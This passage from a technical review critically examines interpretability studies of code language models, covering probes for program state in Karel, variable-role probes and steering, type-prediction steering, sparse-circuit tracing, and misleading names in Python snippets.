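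Jin and Rinard also probed for later states and suggest that the model encodes what it is going to write. The best probes scored 79.2 percent one command ahead and 77.3 percent two commands ahead. Someone who knew the current state exactly and assumed that it wouldn't change would score 83.9 and 75.6 percent, respectively. The probes had no such exact knowledge, so they may have found some real information about later commands, but the evidence is thin.

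### Changing what the commands mean

A probe trained on many labelled states might itself be executing the program. The hidden states could contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe could have learned to work out the robot's position from these. The usual control, training the probe on random labels, doesn't test this, because random labels follow no rules that a probe could learn.

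Jin and Rinard therefore changed the meanings of the commands but kept the model, its programs and its hidden states the same. They ran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the old hidden states. A probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones if the hidden states contain only a list of commands, but less easily if they already encode the robot's position.

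They tried two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps the left and right turns. "Adversarial" reassigns all five commands: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Suppose the robot starts on open ground at (0, 0) and faces north, with positions given as steps east and steps north:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
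|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

The next table gives the probes' scores for the state after the last command the model had received. For the lower half, the researchers replaced the resulting grids with empty ones and fed the model the program they had used to generate the grids.

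| Resulting grids | Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Linear | 64.4% | 59.9% | 54.8% |
| Visible | One hidden layer | 83.6% | 81.6% | 73.4% |
| Visible | Two hidden layers | 85.6% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Hidden | Linear | 60.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Hidden | One hidden layer | 79.8% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Hidden | Two hidden layers | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.7% |

The original meanings score higher in every row, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a list of commands. But both comparisons have problems.

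The adversarial meanings are harder for any probe. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands turn the robot, and two others affect neither its position nor its direction. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five turn it, so a probe that worked from a bare list of commands would have to track about twice as many turns. With the resulting grids hidden, the linear probe's accuracy over the first five commands of a program was 9 to 25 points lower for direction under the adversarial meanings than under the original ones, 1 to 5 points lower for position, and hardly lower for obstacles.

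Flip is a fairer comparison because it keeps the same number of turns and moves. But the model has also received the resulting grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. If its hidden states contain those grids, they help a probe for the original meanings even if the model has never traced a program. When the grids were hidden, the advantage over flip shrank from 1.7–4.5 points to 0.1–0.7 points.

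Jin and Rinard reply that flip is a very strong baseline, since mirroring the original state often gives the flipped one. This is also true when the grids are visible, so it doesn't explain why the gap shrank. A better defence is that the model never received empty grids in training, so it may have traced the program less well when given them. The hidden states clearly contain enough information to work out where the robot is, but how much of that computation the model has already done is less certain than Jin and Rinard's conclusion implies.

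### Memory, meaning and use

Jin and Rinard designed the training data to test whether the model simply remembers states it has seen. Every training program had at least six commands, so the state after three commands, for example, never appeared as the result of a three-command program. The best probe still identified the position correctly 80 percent of the time after three commands, compared with 63 percent after eight. One would expect a steady decline from step-by-step execution, where errors accumulate.

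There are also signs of memorization. The linear probe's accuracy on direction rises from 51.5 percent after five commands to 59.9 percent after six, the shortest length in the training data. The separation by length is also imperfect, because a six-command program that turns left and then right again ends in the same state as a four-command program. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model uses both some recall and some inference, which seems right.

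The experiment was also a reply to Bender and Koller, who argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They allowed that it might learn meaning from programs paired with unit tests, but only if its developers had built in the ability to interpret the tests. The Karel model had no such built-in ability, yet it learned to write programs with the right effects. This counts against their condition regardless of how one interprets the probes. But each program in the model's training data came with five examples of what the program does, and ordinary source code rarely comes with so much information about its effects.

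None of this shows that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command. In the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls that an open question and says the experiments weren't designed to answer it. The 92.4 percent accuracy doesn't answer it either. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* describes transformers that performed well even though the street maps of New York recovered from them contained impossible streets.

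A direct test would be to change the represented direction from north to east and see whether the model's next commands suit a robot facing east. Other researchers had already run a similar test on a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. After they edited the board position in its hidden states, the model's moves fitted the edited board.

### From a readable answer to a usable one

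Newer work comes closer to testing whether a model uses the information a probe can read. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, generated 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers and studied sixteen existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also copied that hidden state into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers run. If the second run gives the right answer, the model's own layers can use the hidden state without going back to the code.

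In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of 38 percent of the network's depth. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because Chen and colleagues count an answer as usable only at a layer where the probe is also correct. The answer can therefore never become usable before the probe finds it. Lucky guesses also make the probe seem to find the answer earlier than it does. A probe that picked one of the ten digits at random at each layer would have a 65 percent chance of being right at least once in ten layers. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings hold when the answer has to be correct for two or three layers in a row, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though the errors at neighbouring layers are probably related.

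The method distinguishes cases where the model never forms a usable answer from cases where it forms one but later layers lose it. When programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share that the model got right after forming a usable answer fell from 42.6 to 12.6 percent, mainly because later layers lost the usable answer more often (47.5 percent of cases, up from 25.4 percent). When function calls were nested three deep instead of one, the share fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent, mostly because the model formed no usable answer.

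When later layers had lost the answer, Chen and colleagues inserted the earlier hidden state into a later layer. This restored the correct output in 47.8 percent of cases on average. So these hidden states influence the output, which the Karel study didn't test.

They also examined why the model did better on a loop than on the same steps written out in sequence. For pairs of programs in which each step changes two linked variables, they copied the output of two late MLP layers from the loop run into the run without the loop. This closed 82.6 percent of the gap in the model's preference for the correct answer, compared with 29.5 percent when the output came from a random program, but it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. The model can therefore process two programs with identical behaviour differently, so a test on one way of writing a computation is weak evidence of how the model handles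 another.

### The job a variable does

Ordinary code is much harder to label with execution states, because most files won't run without their inputs and the rest of the project. Vasson and colleagues instead used variable roles, which one can determine by reading the code. Jorma Sajaniemi defined the eleven roles they used in research on how programmers think. In `last_price`, `count` is a fixed value, since it never changes. A stepper goes through a predictable sequence such as 0, 1, 2. A gatherer accumulates values, a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far, and a one-way flag has two possible values and changes at most once.

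One of their examples runs a benchmark repeatedly and returns the average. Here is a simplified version with some of the names changed:

```python
def average_time(task, runs):
    total = 0.0
    for _ in range(runs):
        result = measure(task)
        total += result
    return total / runs
```

Here `total` is a gatherer. The counterfactual edit replaces `total += result` with `total = result`. Now `total` holds only the latest result, which makes it a most-recent holder. Its name and starting value, the loop and the final division are unchanged.

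The language models in this study process text from left to right, so their input up to the word `total` in the edited line is the same in both versions. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted `print(total)` after that line and read the hidden state at the inserted `total`. In a comparison at one layer per model, probes at the original `total` ranked the unedited program higher in 50 to 59 percent of pairs, close to chance, while probes at the inserted `total` did so in 86 to 92 percent.

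The researchers wrote rules that label variables' roles automatically and applied them to 126,926 files. They then paired each variable that had a role with a similar-looking variable that didn't, and trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the range of the five models' results, each averaged over roles and four layers. The second column covers 4,238 pairs of similar-looking variables, and the third covers 1,698 pairs of original and edited programs.

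| What the classifier reads | AUROC, similar-looking variables | Original ranked above its edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Sparse autoencoder's copy of it | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 autoencoder features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| One autoencoder feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |
| Program text, without a model | 0.740 (on a subset) | 75% |

The classifier in the last row only counts short fragments of the text before the reading point, so it can learn that `+=` often goes with accumulation. It ranks three quarters of the edited pairs correctly, and the hidden states improve on that by 6 to 13 points. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the role that these fragments don't, but the edits often leave clues in the text too. A harder test would change the role without changing the operator, for instance by replacing `total += result` with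 `total += 1`, which turns the gatherer into a stepper.

The variable's name accounts for little of the result. When Vasson and colleagues gave the variables neutral names, the AUROC on a subset of pairs fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points (out of 100). They left other identifiers unchanged, so `result` and `runs` could still give hints.

On the edited pairs, the autoencoder's copy of the hidden states does about as well as the text fragments, so it loses much of what made the hidden states more informative than the text. Single features can be misleading even when they seem to have a clear meaning. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature that best identified one-way flags is described as "boolean data types". Its AUROC was 0.949 on similar-looking variables but 0.354 on edited programs, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the variable is still a Boolean after the edit, so the feature stays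 active even though the variable is no longer a one-way flag.

Errors in the labels limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Vasson and colleagues compared their rules with human judgement on 660 variables. The roles that the rules assigned matched human judgement 86 percent of the time, but the rules found only 68 percent of the roles that people found. Some variables in the "no role" half of the pairs therefore probably have the role. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the rules may do better on typical code. Language models, rather than people, reviewed the edited programs.

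### Why ranking and classification disagree

Although the probes on hidden states usually ranked the original above its edit, at fixed thresholds they still classified 68 to 71 percent of the edited programs as having the role. An invented example shows how the two results fit together:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Program B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The probe ranks both pairs correctly because the edit lowers the score each time. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies three of the four programs correctly but accepts the edited version of A. No threshold gets all four right, since it would have to be above 0.7 to reject A's edited version and below 0.6 to accept B's original. Ranking within a pair cancels out everything the two versions share, such as a loop, a starting value of zero and the name `total`, while a fixed threshold has to work across programs that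 differ in all of these.

The choice of threshold adds to the problem because Vasson and colleagues set it using similar-looking variables from other code, few of which are near misses like the edited `total`. If those variables mostly score around 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 separates them well from real gatherers. The edited program still has almost everything that usually surrounds a gatherer, so its score may fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and stay above the threshold. The published balanced accuracies, 0.61 to 0.64, imply that the same probes classified over 90 percent of the originals as gatherers. The edit therefore changed the classification in only about a quarter of the cases.

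Suppose a team uses these probes to build a tool that warns when a variable called `total` doesn't accumulate anything. If a programmer types `=` instead of `+=`, the result is a near miss that the probes usually accept. The team would need to include such near misses in the data it uses to set the threshold, and the tool might still miss many of them. It could do much better if it could compare the line with its previous version, as it can when reviewing a change.

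Asking the models directly didn't work well either. In a separate test, Vasson and colleagues gave twelve models the definition of a role and asked whether a variable had it. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was correct 72.1 percent of the time when given eight worked examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### From reading a role to changing it

If a direction in the hidden states marks gatherers, removing it might make a model solve a problem without a running total. Vasson and colleagues tested this on three Gemma models writing solutions to simple Python tasks. They changed the weights so that no layer could add anything along the direction of a chosen autoencoder feature, then counted how often a role in the normal solution was missing from the new one. A task can count several times, once for each feature tested.

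| Model | Role gone | Role gone, tests passed | Role gone, tests passed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

A program can lose its running total by turning into nonsense, so the first column of results is not enough to show control over the role. In Gemma 3 4B, both programs parsed without errors in only 4 of the 30 gatherer cases. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one randomly chosen feature.

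The low numbers in the other columns may partly reflect how often the models failed without any intervention, since they solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks. Comparing the result with random features accounts for this. Intervening on the chosen features was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more likely to remove the role and still produce code that passed the tests than intervening on random ones, but the confidence intervals all include zero.

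If a task can hardly be solved without a running total, even a perfectly precise removal of gatherers from the model would make its program fail. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the removal was precise or damaged the model more generally. One could check whether the altered model still solves tasks that don't need gatherers.

Adding a direction avoids this difficulty, because Vasson and colleagues tested it on tasks where the reference solution contains the role but the model's normal output doesn't. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the representative features introduced the role in only 10 to 19 percent of cases. Across all three models, the rate at which adding features both introduced the role and passed the tests was 0.9 to 1.9 points higher for representative features than for random ones, again with intervals that include zero.

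In another experiment, they chose the steering strength on separate tasks and allowed almost no loss of correct programs. The best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role. In the eleventh, steering along a probe's direction introduced a most-wanted holder in three of five tasks, but only one of those programs passed its tests, and a random direction also produced one.

Steering repaired some programs. One steered model replaced a stub that just returned 0 with a working search for the most frequent item. But several repaired programs didn't contain the role the direction was supposed to add, so the role can't explain those repairs.

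These experiments don't rule out that the models use variable roles. The features were selected because they respond to a role in finished code, at a point after the line that determines it. A feature that responds to `total += result` after the line is written may play no part in producing it. Directions taken from just before the model writes the line might work better. The strengths used in the main experiments are also hard to compare between models, because the researchers couldn't trace the source of most of the settings. For now, a probe's success at detecting a role is not evidence that a tool based on it can control that role. Attempts to steer models towards correct code have met a similar trade-off, repairing some programs and breaking others.

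### Artificial and ordinary code

In the Karel experiment, the researchers know the robot's exact state after each command, and they can follow one model throughout training, starting with its first repetitive programs. They also know every program in the training data, so they can test for memorisation. With Gemma, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the training data contained a particular benchmark function. Karel also has no names, comments or familiar idioms, so the model can't get the answer from a variable called `total`.

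A model can learn something about the effects of commands from predicting text, at least when the text includes examples of those effects. But Karel programs have no variables, loops or conditions, so the Karel result doesn't show whether a commercial assistant keeps track of the value of `count`. The study of variable roles is more relevant because it uses ordinary code, with four languages in its main tests and models that people use. The explanation for its results is less certain, though, because roles correlate with idioms, and idioms vary. For steppers, the AUROC ranged from 0.682 in JavaScript to 0.972 in Python, so a good result in one language doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

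Short generated Python programs lie between the two. Researchers can run them to get the answers, and they can use existing models. Jin and Rinard's test would also work there, because it changes what the probe has to predict and leaves the model's input alone. Researchers could recompute the answers with addition and subtraction swapped, train a second probe on the same hidden states, and see how much worse it does than the first. The prompt would contain no results that favour the ordinary meaning, which would remove the main weakness of the flip comparison in Karel.

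## Predicting types when names mislead

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of Karel's commands without changing the model's input. Renaming instead changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so a model that relies on behaviour should give the same answer before and after. Type prediction suits this test because a type-checker, which looks for mismatched types without running the program, can automatically reject many wrong answers.

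### Three names for one parameter

Here is `last_price` in Python, with one type missing:

```python
def last_price(prices: list[float], count: ___) -> float:
    return prices[count - 1]
```

The missing type is `int`. The name `count` suggests it, and the body requires it because Python accepts only whole numbers as list positions. Renaming `count` to `v1` in both places removes the cue from the name, while renaming it to `title` introduces a false one. A model that uses the body still predicts `int` in both cases. A model that uses only the name has no evidence for any type when the name is `v1`, and will probably predict `str`, Python's type for text, when it is `title`.

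Type annotations are optional in Python and TypeScript. Companies such as Airbnb, Dropbox and Slack have spent years adding them to old code by hand, so a model that did this reliably would be valuable. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, define the task as choosing an unannotated variable and annotating it so that the program still passes the type-checker. The vague type `any` always passes, so a useful prediction must also be precise.

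They started with real programs from GitHub in which a model predicted a type correctly, then made random edits one after another until the model's answer changed. Each edit renamed a parameter, renamed a type the program defines, gave a built-in type a new name, or deleted some other annotation. None of these edits changes what the program does. The new names were arbitrary, like `v1` above, rather than deliberately misleading, like `title`.

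In one example, a class for the messaging system Kafka has a parameter called `config` of type `dict`. After Lucchetti and Guha renamed the parameter to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type that it had made up.

This failure is less clear than it looks, because the edit removed real evidence of the type even though it preserved the program's behaviour. In the fragment Lucchetti and Guha print, the program only passes `config` to two other functions, `get_producer_config` and `get_loader_config`, and nothing there shows that it is a `dict`. They write that all the information necessary for predicting the type is still in the program after the edits, which is true of `last_price` but doubtful here. In another of their examples, a function adds a parameter `x: float` to a point's coordinate. Nothing in that code requires `float` either, since `+` also works on integers and strings.

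The procedure also discards every program in which no edit changed the answer. Lucchetti and Guha therefore studied only failures they had searched for, so their results don't show how often renaming makes a model fail.

### From pairs of programs to a direction

Each pair consists of an original program $p^+$, where the model was right, and an edited version $p^-$, where it was wrong. Models trained to fill gaps receive the text before the gap, then the text after it, then a marker at which they write the missing piece. The hidden state at the last token before the answer can therefore contain information from the whole program, including the function body. Lucchetti and Guha saved this state for both programs and averaged the differences:

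$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\big)$$

Here $A_\ell(p)$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $D$ is a set of hundreds of pairs. The researchers then gave the model other edited programs that it had got wrong and added $v_\ell$ to the hidden state at the same position, usually in five neighbouring layers.

The steering experiments used five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the StarCoder, CodeLlama, Qwen and Llama families. Each test set had 100 wrong predictions, and no type was the correct answer for more than four of them. In TypeScript, steering in the middle layers corrected 50 to 60 percent of the predictions when all kinds of edits were allowed, and up to 80 percent when the edits only renamed types. Steering worked best in the later middle layers.

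Lucchetti and Guha (2024), a preprint with the same title, gives exact figures for two of the models and compares them with the effect of adding a random vector. The table shows the share of wrong Python predictions that each method corrected.

| Edit | StarCoderBase-1B, steered | Random vector | StarCoderBase-7B, steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
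| Delete annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

The random vectors repair a surprising number of predictions, probably because the editing stopped as soon as the answer changed. That would leave many programs only just past the point where the model goes wrong, where a push in almost any direction can sometimes restore the correct answer. The steering direction does far better than random vectors for renamed types, but hardly better for renamed variables in the smaller model. In TypeScript, steering repairs 29 percent of that model's predictions and a random vector repairs 26 percent, a difference that could easily be chance on 539 programs. So steering works least well on the edit that most directly tests whether a model relies on variable names.

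Directions computed from one language also work on the other. In the preprint, a TypeScript direction repaired 85 percent of the Python predictions that failed after types were renamed, compared with 90 percent for a Python direction. With a mixture of all edits, the TypeScript direction repaired 27 percent and the Python direction 36 percent. For TypeScript predictions under the same mixture, a Python direction repaired 34 percent and a TypeScript direction 51 percent. Transfer therefore made a quarter to a third fewer repairs on the mixture, so Lucchetti and Guha's description of it as nearly as effective as steering within one language is fair for renamed types but too generous for the mixture.

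### What a repair shows

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations for every program, yet it makes the model predict `int` for one and `str` for another. Since the vector is the same, the difference must come from what the model computed from each program. This is good evidence that the model had information about the right type but did not use it without steering.

It is weaker evidence for the conclusion that Lucchetti and Guha draw, which is that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types that sometimes fails to activate. Suppose a model gives the following scores to three possible answers for two edited programs, and writes whichever scores highest. (These numbers are invented.)

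| Program | `int` | `str` | `Type0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter was called `count` | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Parameter was called `title` | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Both answers are wrong because the model copied the odd name `Type0` from elsewhere in the edited program. A direction that only lowers the score of `Type0` by 1 corrects both, because the right answer is already in second place. The direction only suppresses names that look like placeholders and doesn't activate anything.

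This could well happen in the real experiment, because the edited programs contain names such as `Type0` and `__tmp0` and the originals don't. The average difference between the two groups will partly reflect whether code looks ordinary or artificial, and that part could be similar in Python and TypeScript. One could check this by computing a second direction from programs that contain the same placeholder names but whose types the model still predicts correctly. If this direction repairs just as many predictions, steering mainly cancels the effect of strange-looking names.

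Memorization is another possible explanation. Lucchetti and Guha note that the original files are in the training data of most of the models. A model that has memorized a file may predict `dict` because that type appeared in the same place during training. Renaming would disrupt this recall, and a push towards ordinary-looking code could restore it. Repeating the experiment on programs written after the models were trained could rule this out.

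Even without recalling the answer from memory, a steered model may recover it from other names rather than from what the program does with the variable. In the Kafka example, it could infer `dict` from the names of the two functions that receive the parameter, so the original and repaired predictions would both rely on names.

Lucchetti and Guha also tried putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt, but this almost always did worse than steering. They conclude that the mechanism is difficult to activate by prompting, though a longer or better prompt might do more. They also compared steering with fine-tuning. On renamed Python types, the smaller StarCoderBase did about equally well with either, but steering repaired this edit better than any other.

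Lucchetti and Guha counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from the original annotation, but some of these predictions were valid under their own definition of the task, which only requires the program to pass the type-checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering repaired fewer predictions where more of the "wrong" types already passed (a correlation of −0.69). Most of the types that passed were vaguer than the original, such as `any`, or `dict` instead of `Config`, and steering did not make them more precise. This may partly explain the poor results for renamed variables, since a vaguer type might be a sensible prediction without a helpful name.

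The test sets contain only predictions that were wrong before steering, so they don't measure how many correct predictions steering would break. A team would need to know that before leaving steering on in its annotation tool.

### Two attention heads that track a type

Steering at a single position doesn't reveal how a model determines a variable's type. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in a small model they had trained to be easy to examine. They forced most of its weights to zero so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. The training data was Python code written by GPT-4 models.

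In one task, the model has to continue a program like this:

```python
current = set()
# several more lines
current
```

The next piece of text should be `.add` if `current` is a set, but `+=` if the first line was `current = ""`, which makes it a string. The two programs differ only in the first line, so the model has to carry the type information forward from that line.

At the last line, an attention head can form a query from the name `current`, but the token `set()` doesn't contain that name, so at first its key doesn't match. According to Gao and colleagues, the model solves this in two steps:

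1. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` from the start of the first line to the token `set()`.
2. At the last line, a head in layer 6 looks for tokens that carry the name `current`. It finds `set()`, which now does, and copies the information about the type from there to the end of the program.

This use of a name differs from guessing that `count` is an integer. Here the name links two places in the program, and any other name would work if both places used it. A model that tracked types this way could still predict them after consistent renaming. However, Gao and colleagues traced the circuit on a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`, so the circuit may handle only that name.

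They searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do the task while everything else in the model stayed fixed at its average activity. The target was an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. These components are enough for the task, and the model also needs them, because removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact made performance on the tasks much worse.

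Identifying which components matter does not establish what they do. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in their account of how the model closes a string with the right quotation mark, but for the type circuit they say only that they "believe" their account, based on inspecting the circuit, and they call their diagram rough. For a third circuit, which counts nested brackets, they used their explanation to predict that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and this happened. They report no such prediction for types. A good test would be a program that first sets `current` to a set and later to a string. Two tokens would then carry the same name, and the test would be whether the explanation can be used to predict which one the second head picks.

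They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which has two parts. First, the model's performance must stay the same when a component's activity is replaced with any other value that should be equivalent under the explanation. This held for some tasks but not all. Second, performance must stay the same when the components outside the circuit are replaced with any value they take on ordinary code, not just their average. Early results suggested that this is much harder to achieve. Fixing components at their average does have an advantage over activation patching here, though. If two programs both call the variable `current`, patching from one to the other leaves the copied name unchanged, so patching would miss the first of the two steps.

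It is uncertain whether StarCoder or a commercial assistant does anything similar. Models with so few connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. The task also has only two possible answers and involves none of the classes, imports and calls between functions that make real types hard to predict. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that they work similarly. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to mirror an ordinary one and used them to influence its output, but they did this for quotation marks and line endings, not types. For now, the type circuit is best treated as a hypothesis about larger models. Researchers could test it by looking for a head that copies variable names onto their initial values,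 disabling it, and checking whether type predictions get worse.

### When the name contradicts the code

In both of these studies the names were neutral or consistent. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested misleading names and comments. They say a program has a semantic conflict when the parts that don't run, such as identifiers and comments, suggest different behaviour from the code itself. These conflicts occur when someone changes a function and forgets to update its name or comment.

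They wrote 45 short Python snippets, each in three versions. A simple example of the idea is:

```python
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0   # name and code agree
def is_odd(n):  return n % 2 == 0   # misleading name
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 1   # changed code
```

For the input 4, the second function returns `True`, although its name suggests `False`. Every version of a snippet has the same number of tokens, so it is possible to copy hidden states between versions. The table shows how often four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output correctly.

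| Model | Name and code agree | Misleading cue | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

On average, a conflict lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points. Abdelsalam and colleagues also report Cohen's g, an effect size that is 0 if gains and losses balance and 0.5 if every change is a loss. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, and was 0.50 for CodeLlama with a misleading cue because all 20 snippets whose result changed went from right to wrong.

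The size of the drop depends partly on how the snippets were chosen. A pair was kept only if at least one of the four models answered the consistent version correctly and followed the misleading cue in the other. If exactly one model had failed on each pair and the other three had done equally well on both versions, the average drop would have been 25 points. The effect is real for these snippets, but the 39.7-point drop does not estimate how often a false name would mislead these models in ordinary code.

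Many of the wrong answers matched the cue, and in some conditions these made up as much as 49 percent of all answers. Such matches are less informative for functions like `is_odd`, which return only `True` or `False`, because any wrong answer for them agrees with the cue. The drop in accuracy from the consistent version is better evidence that the cue influenced the answers.

The experiment lacks a version with a neutral name, such as `f`, so one can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing a helpful cue and how much from gaining a harmful one. If a model scored 80 percent with `is_even`, 75 with `f` and 40 with `is_odd`, it could use the code well enough without a helpful name, but the misleading name overrode the code. If it scored 45 percent with `f` instead, it could hardly use the code and was relying on the name. A tool would need a different fix for each problem.

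### Following the conflict through the layers

Abdelsalam and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the conflict affects the answer. In models with 28 or 32 layers, they copied hidden states between the consistent and conflicting versions in both directions, one token and one layer at a time. The model's preference between the two possible outputs differs between the versions, and they measured how much of this difference each patch recovered.

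| Where they patched | Median best recovery | Typical layer |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 1.01 | 2 |
| Tokens in between | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| The last token before the answer | 1.00 | 23–26 |

The first and last rows would look much the same for almost any pair of prompts. In layer 2, a hidden state still mostly represents its own token, so replacing it has nearly the same effect as changing that token in the text. Near the end of the network, the state at the last token is about to be decoded into the answer, so copying it into the other prompt transfers the answer too.

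In one example with Qwen2.5, the cue changed from "even" to "odd". The hidden state at "odd" affected the answer in the early layers, and in later layers so did the state at the `0` in the code, although the `0` itself was the same in both versions. Information from the cue had evidently reached that token and influenced the answer from there. By the middle layers, then, the name may already have changed how the model represents the code, rather than being used only after the code had been processed.

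Tokens like this were rare. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only those with a recovery of at least 0.3, and half of the 720 patching runs had at most one such token. The median recovery of 0.52 is also higher than it would be without the cut-off, which excludes weaker effects. The researchers didn't determine which attention heads move the information, and they present the results as a way to narrow down where to look.

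### Tests that repeat the mistake

The same four models also wrote unit tests, short programs that check a function's output for given inputs. When names and code agreed, 78 to 90 percent of the checks matched what the function did. The share fell to 50 to 71 percent with a misleading cue and to 34 to 53 percent with changed code.

Abdelsalam and colleagues count a check as correct if it agrees with what the code does, which makes sense for predicting outputs but is debatable for tests. Suppose a programmer types `== 1` by mistake in a function called `is_even`. A check that `is_even(4)` is `True` would fail and expose the bug. A model that ignored the name and described the faulty code would write tests that pass and hide the bug. The researchers acknowledge that neither the name nor the code should automatically be trusted, so some of the "incorrect" checks may be good ones.

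Up to 15 percent of the checks were consistent with both the function's name and its code. For example, if a function called `is_above` uses `>=` instead of `>`, comparing 7 with 5 won't reveal the mismatch, but comparing 5 with 5 will. Checks that miss the mismatch are harder to defend, because a developer who sees them pass will probably assume that the name and the code agree.

### When relying on a name is sound

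Several studies have found that code models depend heavily on names. Lucchetti and Guha cite Hooda and colleagues (2024) as finding that renaming variables or reordering conditions can greatly affect language models' performance on programming tasks. Wang and colleagues examined programs for which CodeBERT wrote documentation, and in about half of them the decisive fragment consisted only of identifiers. This is consistent with the extra attention that such models give to method names.

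Other results suggest that models can do without informative names. In the study of variable roles, giving variables neutral names hardly affected the probes' results. Llama 3.1 still predicted the right output for 64 percent of the snippets with misleading cues, even though Abdelsalam and colleagues had chosen snippets that misled at least one model.

These findings are compatible because the tests differ. A neutral name removes evidence, which a model can make up for if the rest of the program contains enough, whereas a false name adds evidence for the wrong answer. A model can also represent a variable's role correctly and still base its answer on the name.

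Whether the reliance is a shortcut depends on what else the program reveals. For types, one can write this down with Bayes' rule. If names and usage are independent once the type $t$ is fixed, then

$$P(t \mid \text{name}, \text{code}) \propto P(t)\,P(\text{name}\mid t)\,P(\text{code}\mid t)$$

Suppose a function only stores its parameter `count`, that storing works equally well for whole numbers and text, and that both types are equally common. If programmers call 40 in 10,000 whole numbers `count` but only 1 in 10,000 pieces of text, the odds are 40 to 1 in favour of `int`, so `int` is the best guess and a model that ignored the name would do worse. Now suppose the function calls `count.upper()`, which converts text to capital letters. Whole numbers have no such operation, so $P(\text{code}\mid \texttt{int})$ is 0, and `int` is wrong whatever the parameter is called. A model that still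 predicts `int` is using the name as a shortcut.

A model should therefore use a name only to choose among the types that the code allows. The Kafka example is a poor test of this because renaming `config` removed the best available evidence of its type, so some change in the prediction was reasonable. The `last_price` example is a good test because the array access determines the type of `count`, so renaming it should not change the prediction.

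The code determines a program's output, so a model predicting that output should never let a name override the code, at least when all of it is in the prompt. Names are often the best evidence of what the programmer intended when a model is writing documentation or tests. If the name and the code disagree, the most useful response is to report the disagreement, which none of these experiments let the models do.

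A team could test its own type-annotation tool by taking a random sample of its code, picking variables whose type the code determines, and renaming each one twice, once neutrally and once misleadingly. The team should count the predictions that stay the same as well as those that change, since otherwise it only collects failures. Running the type-checker on every predicted annotation would automatically catch many that contradict the code, but the checker would always accept `any`.

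## Generated code: whether a model signals its own errors

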